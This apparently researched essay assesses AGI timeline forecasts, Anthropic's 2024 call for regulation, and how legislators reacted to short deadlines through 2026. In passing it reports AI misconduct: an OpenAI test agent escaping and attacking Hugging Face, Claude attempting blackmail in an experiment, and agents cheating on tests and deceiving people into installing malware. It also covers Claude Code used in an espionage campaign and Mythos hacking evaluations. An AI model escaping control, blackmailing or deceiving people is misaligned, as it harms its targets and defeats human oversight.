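The forecasts that reach the newspapers come mostly from people who run AI companies. In 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year." The forum writer jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year, calls this mostly false but says AI is so uneven that it is hard to judge. In 2025, Musk said that digital superintelligence, meaning something "smarter than any human at anything," might come that year and if not, "next year for sure," which sets a deadline of December 31, 2026. AI has outdone mathematicians on some famous problems this year, but "at anything" is an extremely high bar, and even Google DeepMind still needs people to help with most of its code changes.

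In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code." jessicata judged this false by September 2025 and refused to count lines of code, because anyone can write a script that produces millions of useless ones. Commenters objected that Amodei might have meant lines of code, though one linked to an evaluation that found the claim untrue by that measure even at Anthropic. By October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code. Amodei seems to have predicted the direction of programming correctly but expected the change too soon, and the size of his error depends on what "the code" means.

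Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents may "join the workforce" that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. That seems harsh, since he wrote only "may", and by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year. The ledger scores one of its five settled forecasts as correct, the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Five is a very small sample, and the site chooses the "loudest" predictions.

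Bold forecasts are sometimes accurate. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, thought world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy." Schmidt was roughly right, though Marcus did better with his own prediction that no system would solve more than four of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2025.

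In 2025, Anthropic expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, so this forecast can soon be checked. A commenter on jessicata's list points out that it is more modest than it sounds, because Anthropic mentioned tasks that take hours, days or perhaps weeks, whereas the discoveries that win Nobel Prizes usually take years. Amodei's essay of June 2026 suggests that he now expects powerful AI somewhat later.

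jessicata found that most of the graded predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, whereas Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated it. Both can be right because they looked at different people. Someone who expects nothing special next year rarely announces it, so a list of striking predictions will contain mostly optimists. Todd's panel members all had to answer the same questions, including those who found the whole subject overblown.

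Todd thinks company heads were only slightly too optimistic. He estimates that things they said would happen in six months usually happened in six to eighteen.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

No AGI forecast has been checked more thoroughly than *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Published on April 3, 2025, it is a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Clumsy AI agents appear in 2025, AI automates much of coding in early 2026, and China brings its AI companies together in mid-2026. During 2027, AI takes over the rest of the programming and then the research, and becomes superintelligent. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down.

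Many readers of *AI 2027* took 2027 as the year its authors thought AGI would more likely than not arrive. In November 2025, they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder, the milestone that sets off the scenario's final year, was 2030.

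The authors first graded their predictions in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of real progress with the scenario's for each number in it, and estimates that progress overall was about 65 percent as fast. At that pace, the scenario's final year would begin 32 months after publication instead of 21, in December 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. The authors thought the real dates would be later still, because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

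AI 2027 overestimated some developments and underestimated others. It predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The scenario gave its fictional company OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, while the real American companies were within about two months of each other. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories raises the forecast's overall grade from 65 percent to 75, but almost half of those predictions are about computing power.

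By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace of AI progress at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in AI 2027. It had dropped some of the older predictions, including the SWE-bench score, so this grade and the earlier one don't measure quite the same thing. It marked the section on China as a miss because the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects. It also doubted that any American company was as secure as OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, was supposed to be by then. The largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI.

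Revenue far exceeded the scenario's forecast. According to Todd, the scenario's leading company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was actually about $65 billion.

In November, METR published its estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was now speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, a level *AI 2027* had projected for five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then at under 4 percent. They considered several explanations for the error and reached no firm conclusion. If METR's estimate is right, a group that critics thought alarmist had underestimated the speed-up, the most important number in its scenario.

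The forecasters deserve credit for publishing figures that could be proved wrong, and for publishing the grades. But they grade their own work, and some of the correct predictions were easy. They admit, for example, that one correct passage about how companies train their models was already true when they wrote it.

Kokotajlo also had an earlier success with a 2021 essay predicting the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says someone reading it in 2025 could have mistaken it for a garbled but "basically reasonable" history. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, co-authored *AI 2027*, but readers can judge the 2021 essay for themselves.

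All of these checks cover the part of the scenario before AI takes over research. The scenario's claims about 2027, including how quickly superintelligence follows, are much harder to get right, and nobody can check them yet.

### Why it is so hard to keep score

Weather forecasters make hundreds of predictions a year, so anyone can check whether it rains on about 70 percent of the days when they forecast a 70 percent chance of rain. This match between stated chances and actual frequencies is called calibration. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can check a forecaster's calibration on AGI this way.

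People may not agree on whether AGI has arrived. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027." Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), points out that the report doesn't define AGI. This is unusual for Benaich, who otherwise scores his predictions strictly. He counts a prediction with several conditions as fully correct only if all of them come true, and by that rule he gave himself two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the previous year.

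The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, by contrast, defines AGI numerically, as AI that outperforms the top tenth of human experts on 90 percent of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the cost. The panel's median forecast is 2050. If *Nature*'s contributors were right that AGI already existed in February 2026, Benaich could claim success without any further improvement in AI, but under the panel's definition he might have to wait a long time.

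Even with a perfect definition, a single miss says little about a forecast that comes with a probability. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within eighteen months and another gives it 10 percent. If it doesn't arrive, the first had given that result a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.9. The evidence favors the second forecaster by

0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 to 1

Someone who began by trusting them equally should now be 64 percent confident in the second. That is hardly a refutation of the first. If both repeat their forecasts for the next eighteen months, and again for the eighteen after that, and AGI still doesn't arrive, the ratios multiply:

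1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 5.8 to 1

After four and a half years without AGI, the listener should be about 85 percent confident in the second forecaster. If AGI instead arrives within the first eighteen months, that favors the first forecaster by 5 to 1, because he gave it a 50 percent chance and the second gave it 10 percent. This evidence for the first forecaster would be about as strong as the evidence against him from four and a half years without AGI.

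When forecasts are closer together, it is much harder to tell which is more accurate. If AGI has a constant yearly chance of arriving, eighteen months without it favors a ten-year median over a five-year median by only 1.1 to 1. It would take about 25 years without AGI for those odds to reach 5.8 to 1.

Forecasts that give small probabilities are even harder to check. Cotra gave a 5 percent chance that by the end of 2026 an AI would outdo the best human expert in every field. If the year ends without one, her forecast will look sensible, but so would a forecast of 1 percent or 15 percent. Grace's survey respondents in 2023 gave a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, and they could defend those answers whether AGI comes next year or in 2060.

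Simon's and Musk's forecasts are easier to judge than Good's because they left no room for doubt. Simon's 1965 forecast failed when its 1985 deadline passed, and Musk's "for sure" is just as easy to refute. Good wrote only "more probable than not," so the missed deadline of 2000 counts against him much less, even though the machine he predicted was more ambitious than Simon's.

Forecasts can also be conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government or company slows development and AGI doesn't arrive by the predicted date, nobody will know whether the forecast would have come true without the slowdown.

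### What a good record on benchmarks is worth

Because AGI dates are hard to score, it is reasonable, up to a point, to trust the forecasters who have done best on questions that have already been resolved. People who expected AI to stall in 2025 were wrong about something that affects every AGI forecast, and they should have moved their AGI dates earlier.

However, the recent record contains less evidence than the number of questions suggests. Todd attributes his early misses largely to one uncertainty. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so his forecasts were too low on one test after another. If ten benchmarks all follow the same trend, getting all ten right is closer to one correct forecast than to ten. The next surprise may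 be a slowdown, in which case the same forecaster would be wrong on all ten.

Forecasting skill also seems to transfer poorly between kinds of question. Superforecasters, who earned that name by predicting political events, did badly on AI. Cotra predicted benchmark scores more accurately than revenue, even though both concerned the same companies in the same year.

The gap between benchmarks and jobs may be wider still. The best AI score on FrontierMath rose from about 2 percent in December 2024 to 94 percent in September 2026. Todd sees no large effect on GDP or employment over that period, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected. Someone who had predicted every FrontierMath score exactly would still have had little idea when AI would be able to do most people's work.

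Todd's rule of thumb, that events take between one and three times as long as company heads say, is probably the most practical lesson from this record. By that rule, "AGI in eighteen months," said in December 2026, means some time between June 2028 and June 2031. But the rule is based on claims about the next few months, over a period when AI was speeding up. Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and it has already taken more than three times that long.

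## What happened in the eighteen months after Anthropic's warning of October 2024?

Anthropic's deadline is one of the few in the current debate that have already passed. On October 31, 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act on AI policy "in the next eighteen months" because the window for preventing risks was "closing fast." That period ended on April 30, 2026.

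Anthropic's eighteen months were a deadline for action. The post contains no forecast of AGI, and Anthropic admitted that it did not know exactly when the real dangers would arrive. It was mainly worried that people would use AI for cyberattacks or to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About a year earlier, it had warned that the most advanced models might pose real risks of both kinds within two to three years, or between late 2025 and late 2026. By October 2024 it thought those risks were "substantially closer."

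Much of the evidence was test scores. The score on SWE-bench, a bug-fixing test, rose from 1.96 percent in October 2023 to 49 percent a year later, though the second figure comes from a revised version that leaves out flawed problems. On the hardest part of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, AI went from 38.8 to 77.3 percent in ten months, close to the 81.2 percent that human experts score. Anthropic's testers also found that models could already help with many hacking tasks.

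The evidence about weapons was weaker, because answering questions as well as a chemist with a PhD does not show that a model can help someone make nerve gas. Anthropic conceded that AI still added relatively little to what people could do with existing software and the internet, but said that the help it gave was growing rapidly.

Anthropic wanted three things from regulation:

- Transparency. Companies would have to publish safety policies like Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards once a model reaches specified capabilities. They would also publish risk evaluations for each new generation of models, and someone would check that these were accurate.
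- Incentives to make the policies good. Otherwise a company could publish a feeble policy and follow it faithfully. Anthropic was unsure how best to do this, but suggested that regulators could set a standard or list the dangers each policy must cover.
- Simplicity. The rules should be narrow and easy to follow.

It preferred a federal law but feared that Congress would be too slow, so it wanted the states as a backstop.

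### What AI could do by April 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it describes in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Separate AI programs monitor conversations and block help with weapons. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives the company a chance to notice.

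Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, but it could no longer easily rule that out and wanted to try them before they became necessary. In June 2026, Amodei still wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks. So by Anthropic's own account, the part of its warning about weapons had not come true by the deadline.

The cyber half of the warning held up much better. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The company believed the attackers were working for the Chinese state. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers broke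 into only a small number of their targets. All of these details come from Anthropic.

On April 7, 2026, about three weeks before the deadline, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

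The best independent check comes from the British government's AI Security Institute. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reports that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of its expert-level hacking exercises. No AI could solve any of these before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

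But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute could therefore conclude that Mythos Preview can attack small, badly protected networks once it has access to them, but it could not say whether the model would beat a well-defended one. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. A later version of Mythos passed all of the institute's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

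In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, which would make them almost five times as great after eighteen months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean about a fourteenfold increase over the same period. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that faster rate.

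Anthropic was right that AI would soon become much better at hacking, but it had an advantage over most forecasters because it was building the models. Its October 2024 post mentions progress on systems that companies had not yet disclosed, and the most dramatic evidence for the warning turned out to be an Anthropic product.

### What governments did

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, eleven months after the warning. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "very light-touch" in an analysis written shortly before the bill passed (*SB 53*, 2025).

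The law requires much of the transparency Anthropic wanted. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The provisions for checking compliance are weaker. The law forbids materially false statements and protects employees who report dangers, but legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would not have started until 2030.

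SB 53 does very little to make the safety frameworks good. It sets no standard for them, and legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. A company that publishes a weak plan and follows it has obeyed the law. Anthropic had described this problem in 2024 but still supported the bill.

SB 53's simple definition of a frontier model can leave out advanced models. It covers only models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, takes more than 10^26 computing operations. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said Anthropic had called the threshold a starting point when it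 backed SB 53, and had recommended a tenth of that figure since June. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that McCandlish said only "most", so Mythos may have used more, and the law may have covered the model that mattered most in April.

New York took longer. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December only after legislators accepted what City & State (2025) describes as essentially a rewrite based on the California law. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, a month before Anthropic's deadline, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, eight months after the deadline. Unlike California's law, the act creates a state office that can write further rules.

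The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks developers of the most advanced models for a safety framework and risk assessments, much as Anthropic had proposed. A late draft still had sections on outside evaluations, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Because the AI Act backs these duties with fines, Europe came closest to Anthropic's second request, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The EU had passed the AI Act before Anthropic's warning, so little of this can be credited to the warning.

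Meanwhile, Congress came close to blocking state AI laws, the opposite of what Anthropic wanted. In 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on such laws. The Senate's version used federal funding to discourage states from regulating AI, and by late June senators were discussing a change under which states that did so would lose only their share of a new $500 million fund. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Anthropic had accepted in 2024 that a federal law might override state ones, but the moratorium would have removed state regulation as a backstop without putting any federal safety rules in its place.

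In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. By March 2026, the White House was also urging Congress to override such laws, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). On April 30, SB 53 was still in force, and Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models.

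### Did the window close?

Electe's *Anthropic Urges Proactive AI Regulation as Technology Advances*, the first article in a small newsletter, summarized Anthropic's post. In June 2026, the newsletter added an editor's note saying that the window "has now closed" because no federal framework had appeared.

There is a good case for this view on cyber risk. By April 2026 an AI could take over a badly protected network without help, and no American law let the government test such a model or stop its release. Only Anthropic's decision kept Mythos Preview from the public. A company that was less cautious or had less money could have sold it, and SB 53 would have required at most some paperwork. Anthropic itself expected such capabilities to spread before long. Governments can still regulate these models, but it is too late to have rules ready before the first one exists.

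It is much less clear that acting on time would have prevented anything. Nothing Anthropic asked for in 2024 would have stopped a company from training a model like Mythos. If Congress had passed all of it in 2025, the model would probably have arrived in the same month. Officials and software makers might have learned about it sooner, which would help when there are thousands of flaws to fix, but that is a smaller benefit than "risk prevention" suggests.

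A good deal of prevention also happened after Mythos Preview was built. Anthropic gave the model to eleven large companies and organizations, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. By October 2026 the company was offering its most capable models to security professionals who passed its checks.

Regulating AI became easier, at least politically, after the deadline. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" in the previous few months, with Mythos Preview as his main example. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July, and members of Congress proposed several serious bills in the autumn. These efforts would not have been worth attempting if the eighteen months had been the last chance to legislate.

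Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough," but that they "felt like all that was possible." He blamed policymakers' indifference and uncertainty about the right rules, and mentioned the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

Governments wasted the eighteen months if policymakers were simply unwilling to act, but the wait had some value if nobody yet knew what rules to write. In 2024 Anthropic was "uncertain about the exact mechanism" for improving companies' safety practices, and by June 2026 it had a specific proposal for testing models.

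But Amodei's account is slightly too favorable to Anthropic. In its 2024 post, Anthropic said that transparency alone would not be enough and asked for incentives as well. The laws it supported in 2025 offered little besides transparency, so a state that passed them would still have fallen short of what Anthropic had called urgent the year before.

The chance to have rules in place before AI became dangerously good at hacking therefore ended at roughly the time Anthropic said it would. Legislators could still pass useful laws after that, so giving up on May 1, 2026 would have been a serious mistake.

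### Which claims could have failed?

The table scores what Anthropic wrote in October 2024 against events up to April 30, 2026.

| Claim | Result | Could it have failed? |
|---|---|---|
| The next generation of models will be better at hacking | Correct | Yes |
| Models might pose real cyber risks within two to three years of late 2023 | Correct by most standards | Only partly, because of "might" and "real" |
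| Models might pose real weapons risks in the same period | Not shown, with some months still to run | Only partly, for the same reason |
| Congress may be too slow | Correct | Yes, if Congress had passed a law |
| Delay might lead to "knee-jerk regulation" | Had not happened | No |
| The window for prevention is closing fast | Disputed | No |
| Governments should act within eighteen months | California, New York and the EU did, at least in part | It is advice, so it can't be true or false in the same way |

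The predictions that clearly came true were fairly easy to make. AI had been getting better at programming for a year, so the next models were likely to be better at hacking. Congress was also likely to act slowly, as it does on most issues.

The claim about the window made the warning urgent, but no outcome could have refuted that claim. If nothing bad had happened by May 2026, Anthropic could have said that the world had been lucky, and if Congress had passed a strong law, the warning would have seemed to work. The post doesn't say how a reader could tell that the window had closed, or why governments had eighteen months rather than twelve or thirty. April 2026 is about the middle of the period in which Anthropic had predicted, in 2023, that the risks would appear. The number may have come from that forecast, or the match may be a coincidence.

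"Act" is also vague. New York met the deadline if signing a law counts as acting, but missed it by eight months if the law has to be in force. A government could have met the deadline by signing a law and still had no rules in force when Mythos Preview appeared.

Anthropic could have made a claim that was easier to test: "By April 30, 2026, an AI will take over a simulated company network without human help, and no American law will let the government block its release." Both parts would have come true, and anyone could have checked them. A similar claim about biological weapons would be harder to settle because nobody can responsibly run the full experiment. Testers must use substitutes such as exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks. This is partly why Anthropic didn't know whether Opus 4 needed its safeguards when it activated them in 2025.

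## Do short deadlines move governments, and what happens when they expire?

Legislators have heard several short deadlines for AI since 2025. The meetings were memorable, but when politicians acted afterward, they were usually reacting to a security incident or an insider's warning, or pursuing an aim they already had. In Kingdon's model of policymaking, a deadline belongs to the problem stream, and it does little without a ready proposal and favorable politics.

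### A hearing on AGI that was mostly about China

In June 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, testified at a hearing on AI held by the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He said it could be possible to build powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. When a member asked how soon the country needed agreed safety tests, he said ideally within a year. His answer put the deadline for action at about June 2026, worked back from his forecast of when powerful AI could arrive.

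Some members of Congress took the subject seriously. Transformer quotes Representative Dusty Johnson: "Anybody who doesn't feel urgency around this issue is not paying attention." Jill Tokuda asked whether one country's loss of control could create an independent superintelligence that the whole world would have to deal with. Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to share human values and obey the laws that apply to people.

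That week Krishnamoorthi did introduce a bill, with John Moolenaar, to ban the US government from using Chinese AI models. It suited the hearing better, because most of the talk there was about beating China, according to *Congress Asks Better Questions* by Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi. Members already saw China as a problem and had a proposal to deal with it, so two of Kingdon's streams, problems and policies, had joined before Clark spoke. Clark's date could even strengthen the case for racing if, as Representative Ritchie Torres thought, the first country to reach superintelligence will probably be the superpower of the century.

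On safety, members had much less to vote for. One asked Clark, the witness who had given the short deadline, whether the law should at least require outsiders to check that companies meet their own safety standards. Clark did not endorse such a rule, replying that it was too early to say because experts first had to design the tests.

Lawmakers also had reasons for alarm other than the date. Neal Dunn asked about an experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer, and when Clark said that testing would help, Dunn answered, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better." A few days later the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. But senators such as Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley were already trying to remove it the week of the hearing, and there is no sign that Clark's date influenced them.

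Clark's year ran out in June 2026. That month Amodei, his own chief executive, was still trying to persuade Congress to require independent tests.

### Two weeks in September 2026

The next burst of attention in Congress came after a summer of security incidents. The order of events helps to separate the causes.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI reveals that an AI agent it was testing escaped and attacked Hugging Face |
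| September 3 | State legislators urge AI companies to slow down |
| By September 9 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a warning about extinction |
| September 9 | Senator Bernie Sanders says he will introduce a ban on superintelligence |
| September 16 | Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra brief senators in private |
| September 23 | Sanders unveils the ban |

Sanders announced the ban a week before the briefing, so Hinton's warning that perhaps one year was left cannot have prompted it. According to Common Dreams, Sanders said at the time that even the people who build AI concede it could endanger humanity's future, a reason that includes no date. Coxon's warning did include a date. He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which was still more than three years away.

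Sanders also had his solution before the problem became news. The Next Web reports that he had written to three AI chief executives asking them to stop building, so he resembles the advocates in Kingdon's book who wait for a chance to push their favorite idea. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he introduced with Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Reason* magazine objected that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

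The briefing lasted an hour. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which revealed the plan for it, described "mounting alarm," and The Next Web predicted that the meeting would shape senators' questions but not produce a bill. Three days after the briefing, Tegmark said that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He was one of the briefers, so he is hardly a neutral judge of how it went.

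Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) describes a December 2023 session at which experts told senators about "doomsday scenarios." Afterward, four senators stressed that it was important for Congress to act, and one of them, Mike Rounds, said the group was considering "five or six" bills. Nearly three years later, Congress still had not passed a federal AI safety law.

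Another bill shows how hard it is to tell what motivates legislators. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) says that Coxon's resignation largely motivated it. But Gold, whose report LaCasse cites, called the bill "in-the-works" and noted that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on a draft. The senators had probably started before Coxon resigned, and his warning then gave them a reason to hurry.

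Cruz said the bill would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats." Coxon had warned about companies racing to build AI that improves itself. If Cruz's description was complete, alarm about self-improving AI was helping to win support for a bill that addressed different dangers.

Other reactions had little to do with forecasts. The state legislators' September 3 statement, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), cited reports of agents cheating on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face. House Democrats began preparing a select committee on AI in case they won the chamber in November, and Representative Bill Foster explained that AI was consistently among the top issues for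 voters in his district. Voter concern belongs to the politics stream, and it would matter to Foster even if AGI were twenty years away.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. It is one of the three serious bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December. The rule would apply whenever a company built such a model, so its supporters don't need a short timeline to argue for it and could cite the July attack alone. By December 4, neither Schiff's bill nor Sanders' had become law.

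California did pass two laws, which Governor Newsom had recently signed when LaCasse wrote in September. One directs a state agency to designate, by January 1, 2028, independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models. The other creates a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. Both dates are well beyond Hinton's one year. A legislature needs months to pass a bill, so the alarm in September cannot have prompted either law.

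A British campaign suggests that advocates can win political support without naming a date. More than 125 UK lawmakers support recognizing superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that AGI could be as little as three years away. But Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, told him, "We have no idea when these systems could come into play." She treated that uncertainty as a reason to act. She was also angry that the attack on Hugging Face had received so little news coverage.

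### Dublin

The EU's national leaders met in Dublin on November 13, the day after The Telegraph published Hinton's remark about eighteen months. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, had already chosen the topics. The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026) lists them as Europe's competitiveness in AI, its dependence on foreign technology, and international cooperation on regulation.

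Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, calls the summit's agenda "competitiveness first." The leaders invited two outsiders to brief them, Hinton and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral. Hinton warned that humanity could be "toast" if people cannot control AI, according to Burne (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' warns humanity could be 'toast'*.

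The industrial part of the agenda produced specific amounts and dates. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expected Europe to raise about €30 billion for seven "gigafactories," or very large AI data centers. She estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider technological independence and promised a financing proposal for the leaders' next meeting, two weeks later. French President Emmanuel Macron announced a gathering of European technology leaders for December 2.

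On safety, Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation. He said the EU would return to the subject in February 2027 and make AI's effects on society a central theme of its Social Summit that year.

The Irish presidency's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* describes the format as one for open discussion and strategic reflection, so nobody should have expected a law. But the leaders' timetable doesn't fit an eighteen-month deadline, which would fall in May 2028. Three of those months will have passed before they take up AI governance again. The industrial plans depend heavily on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which starts more than thirteen months after the meeting and which member states were still fighting over. If the leaders had believed that machines might outsmart people by May 2028, they would presumably have been in a hurry about either AI governance or the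 industrial plans.

The three streams had come together for industry. Leaders agreed that dependence on American technology was a problem, the gigafactories were a ready-made solution, and several governments wanted credit for building them. For safety, there was a problem but no new proposal, and the EU had postponed part of its AI Act in July. Stanciuc attributes the interest in safety to "a year of incidents involving rogue AI agents." Hinton's warning may have helped to secure the discussion in February, but the outcome did not depend on the number he gave.

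### Can officials feel more urgency?

Konrad Seifert thinks advocates misunderstand policymakers. His essay *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency* begins with someone who wanted him to tell diplomats that humanity could end in two or three years unless they agreed on a treaty, national regulation and technical standards. Seifert replies that officials constantly hear such warnings from thousands of impressive scientists, who promote dozens of causes, each with a detailed forecast of catastrophe unless governments act within two to four years. To a busy official, he says, these causes all look about equally serious and complicated.

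According to Seifert, officials take their priorities from the two to five people they trust most, or from a team of perhaps 15 to 50. A team that changed course every time an outsider raised the alarm would soon fall apart, so its senior members learn to resist. Most institutions change their minds only after a shock. He recommends that advocates learn what an official is working on and help with it, even if that only means getting something approved next week. He would press people urgently only if they were already close to him or if losing the relationship would do little harm.

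He also thinks many important people are worried enough about AI but have no clear idea of the threat or of what would reduce it, so he denies that a lack of worry is holding up regulation.

Other advocates say the main obstacle is a lack of political will. Many useful measures, such as incident reporting and outside audits, have already been proposed, but these advocates argue that governments don't adopt them because too few officials believe the danger is real and near. Many of those officials have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. One meeting rarely changes anyone's mind, so the advocates want many independent people to repeat the message. They add that a shocking incident won't be enough by itself, because officials who have never heard of the risk may not recognize the incident as an example of it.

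Seifert offers experience and argument rather than data, and his title goes too far, because members of Congress evidently could feel more urgency in September 2026. Solender's (2026) report, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency." But it took a shock to make them feel that way, as Seifert would have predicted. Cruz responded with a bill about biological and nuclear threats, which also fits Seifert's picture of people who are worried without a clear idea of the threat.

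The other side has a good point about preparation. Klobuchar and her colleagues could move quickly because they had a draft, and Sanders could because he had wanted to stop AI development for some time. If advocates had spent the previous year only making people anxious, Congress would have been alarmed after the July attack but would have had no bill to pass. Roughly the same thing happened at the 2025 hearing, where a short deadline was given without a proposed rule. So an advocate with limited time is probably better off drafting a bill and getting to know the staff who will handle it than persuading a minister to change "three years" to "eighteen months."

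### Climate deadlines

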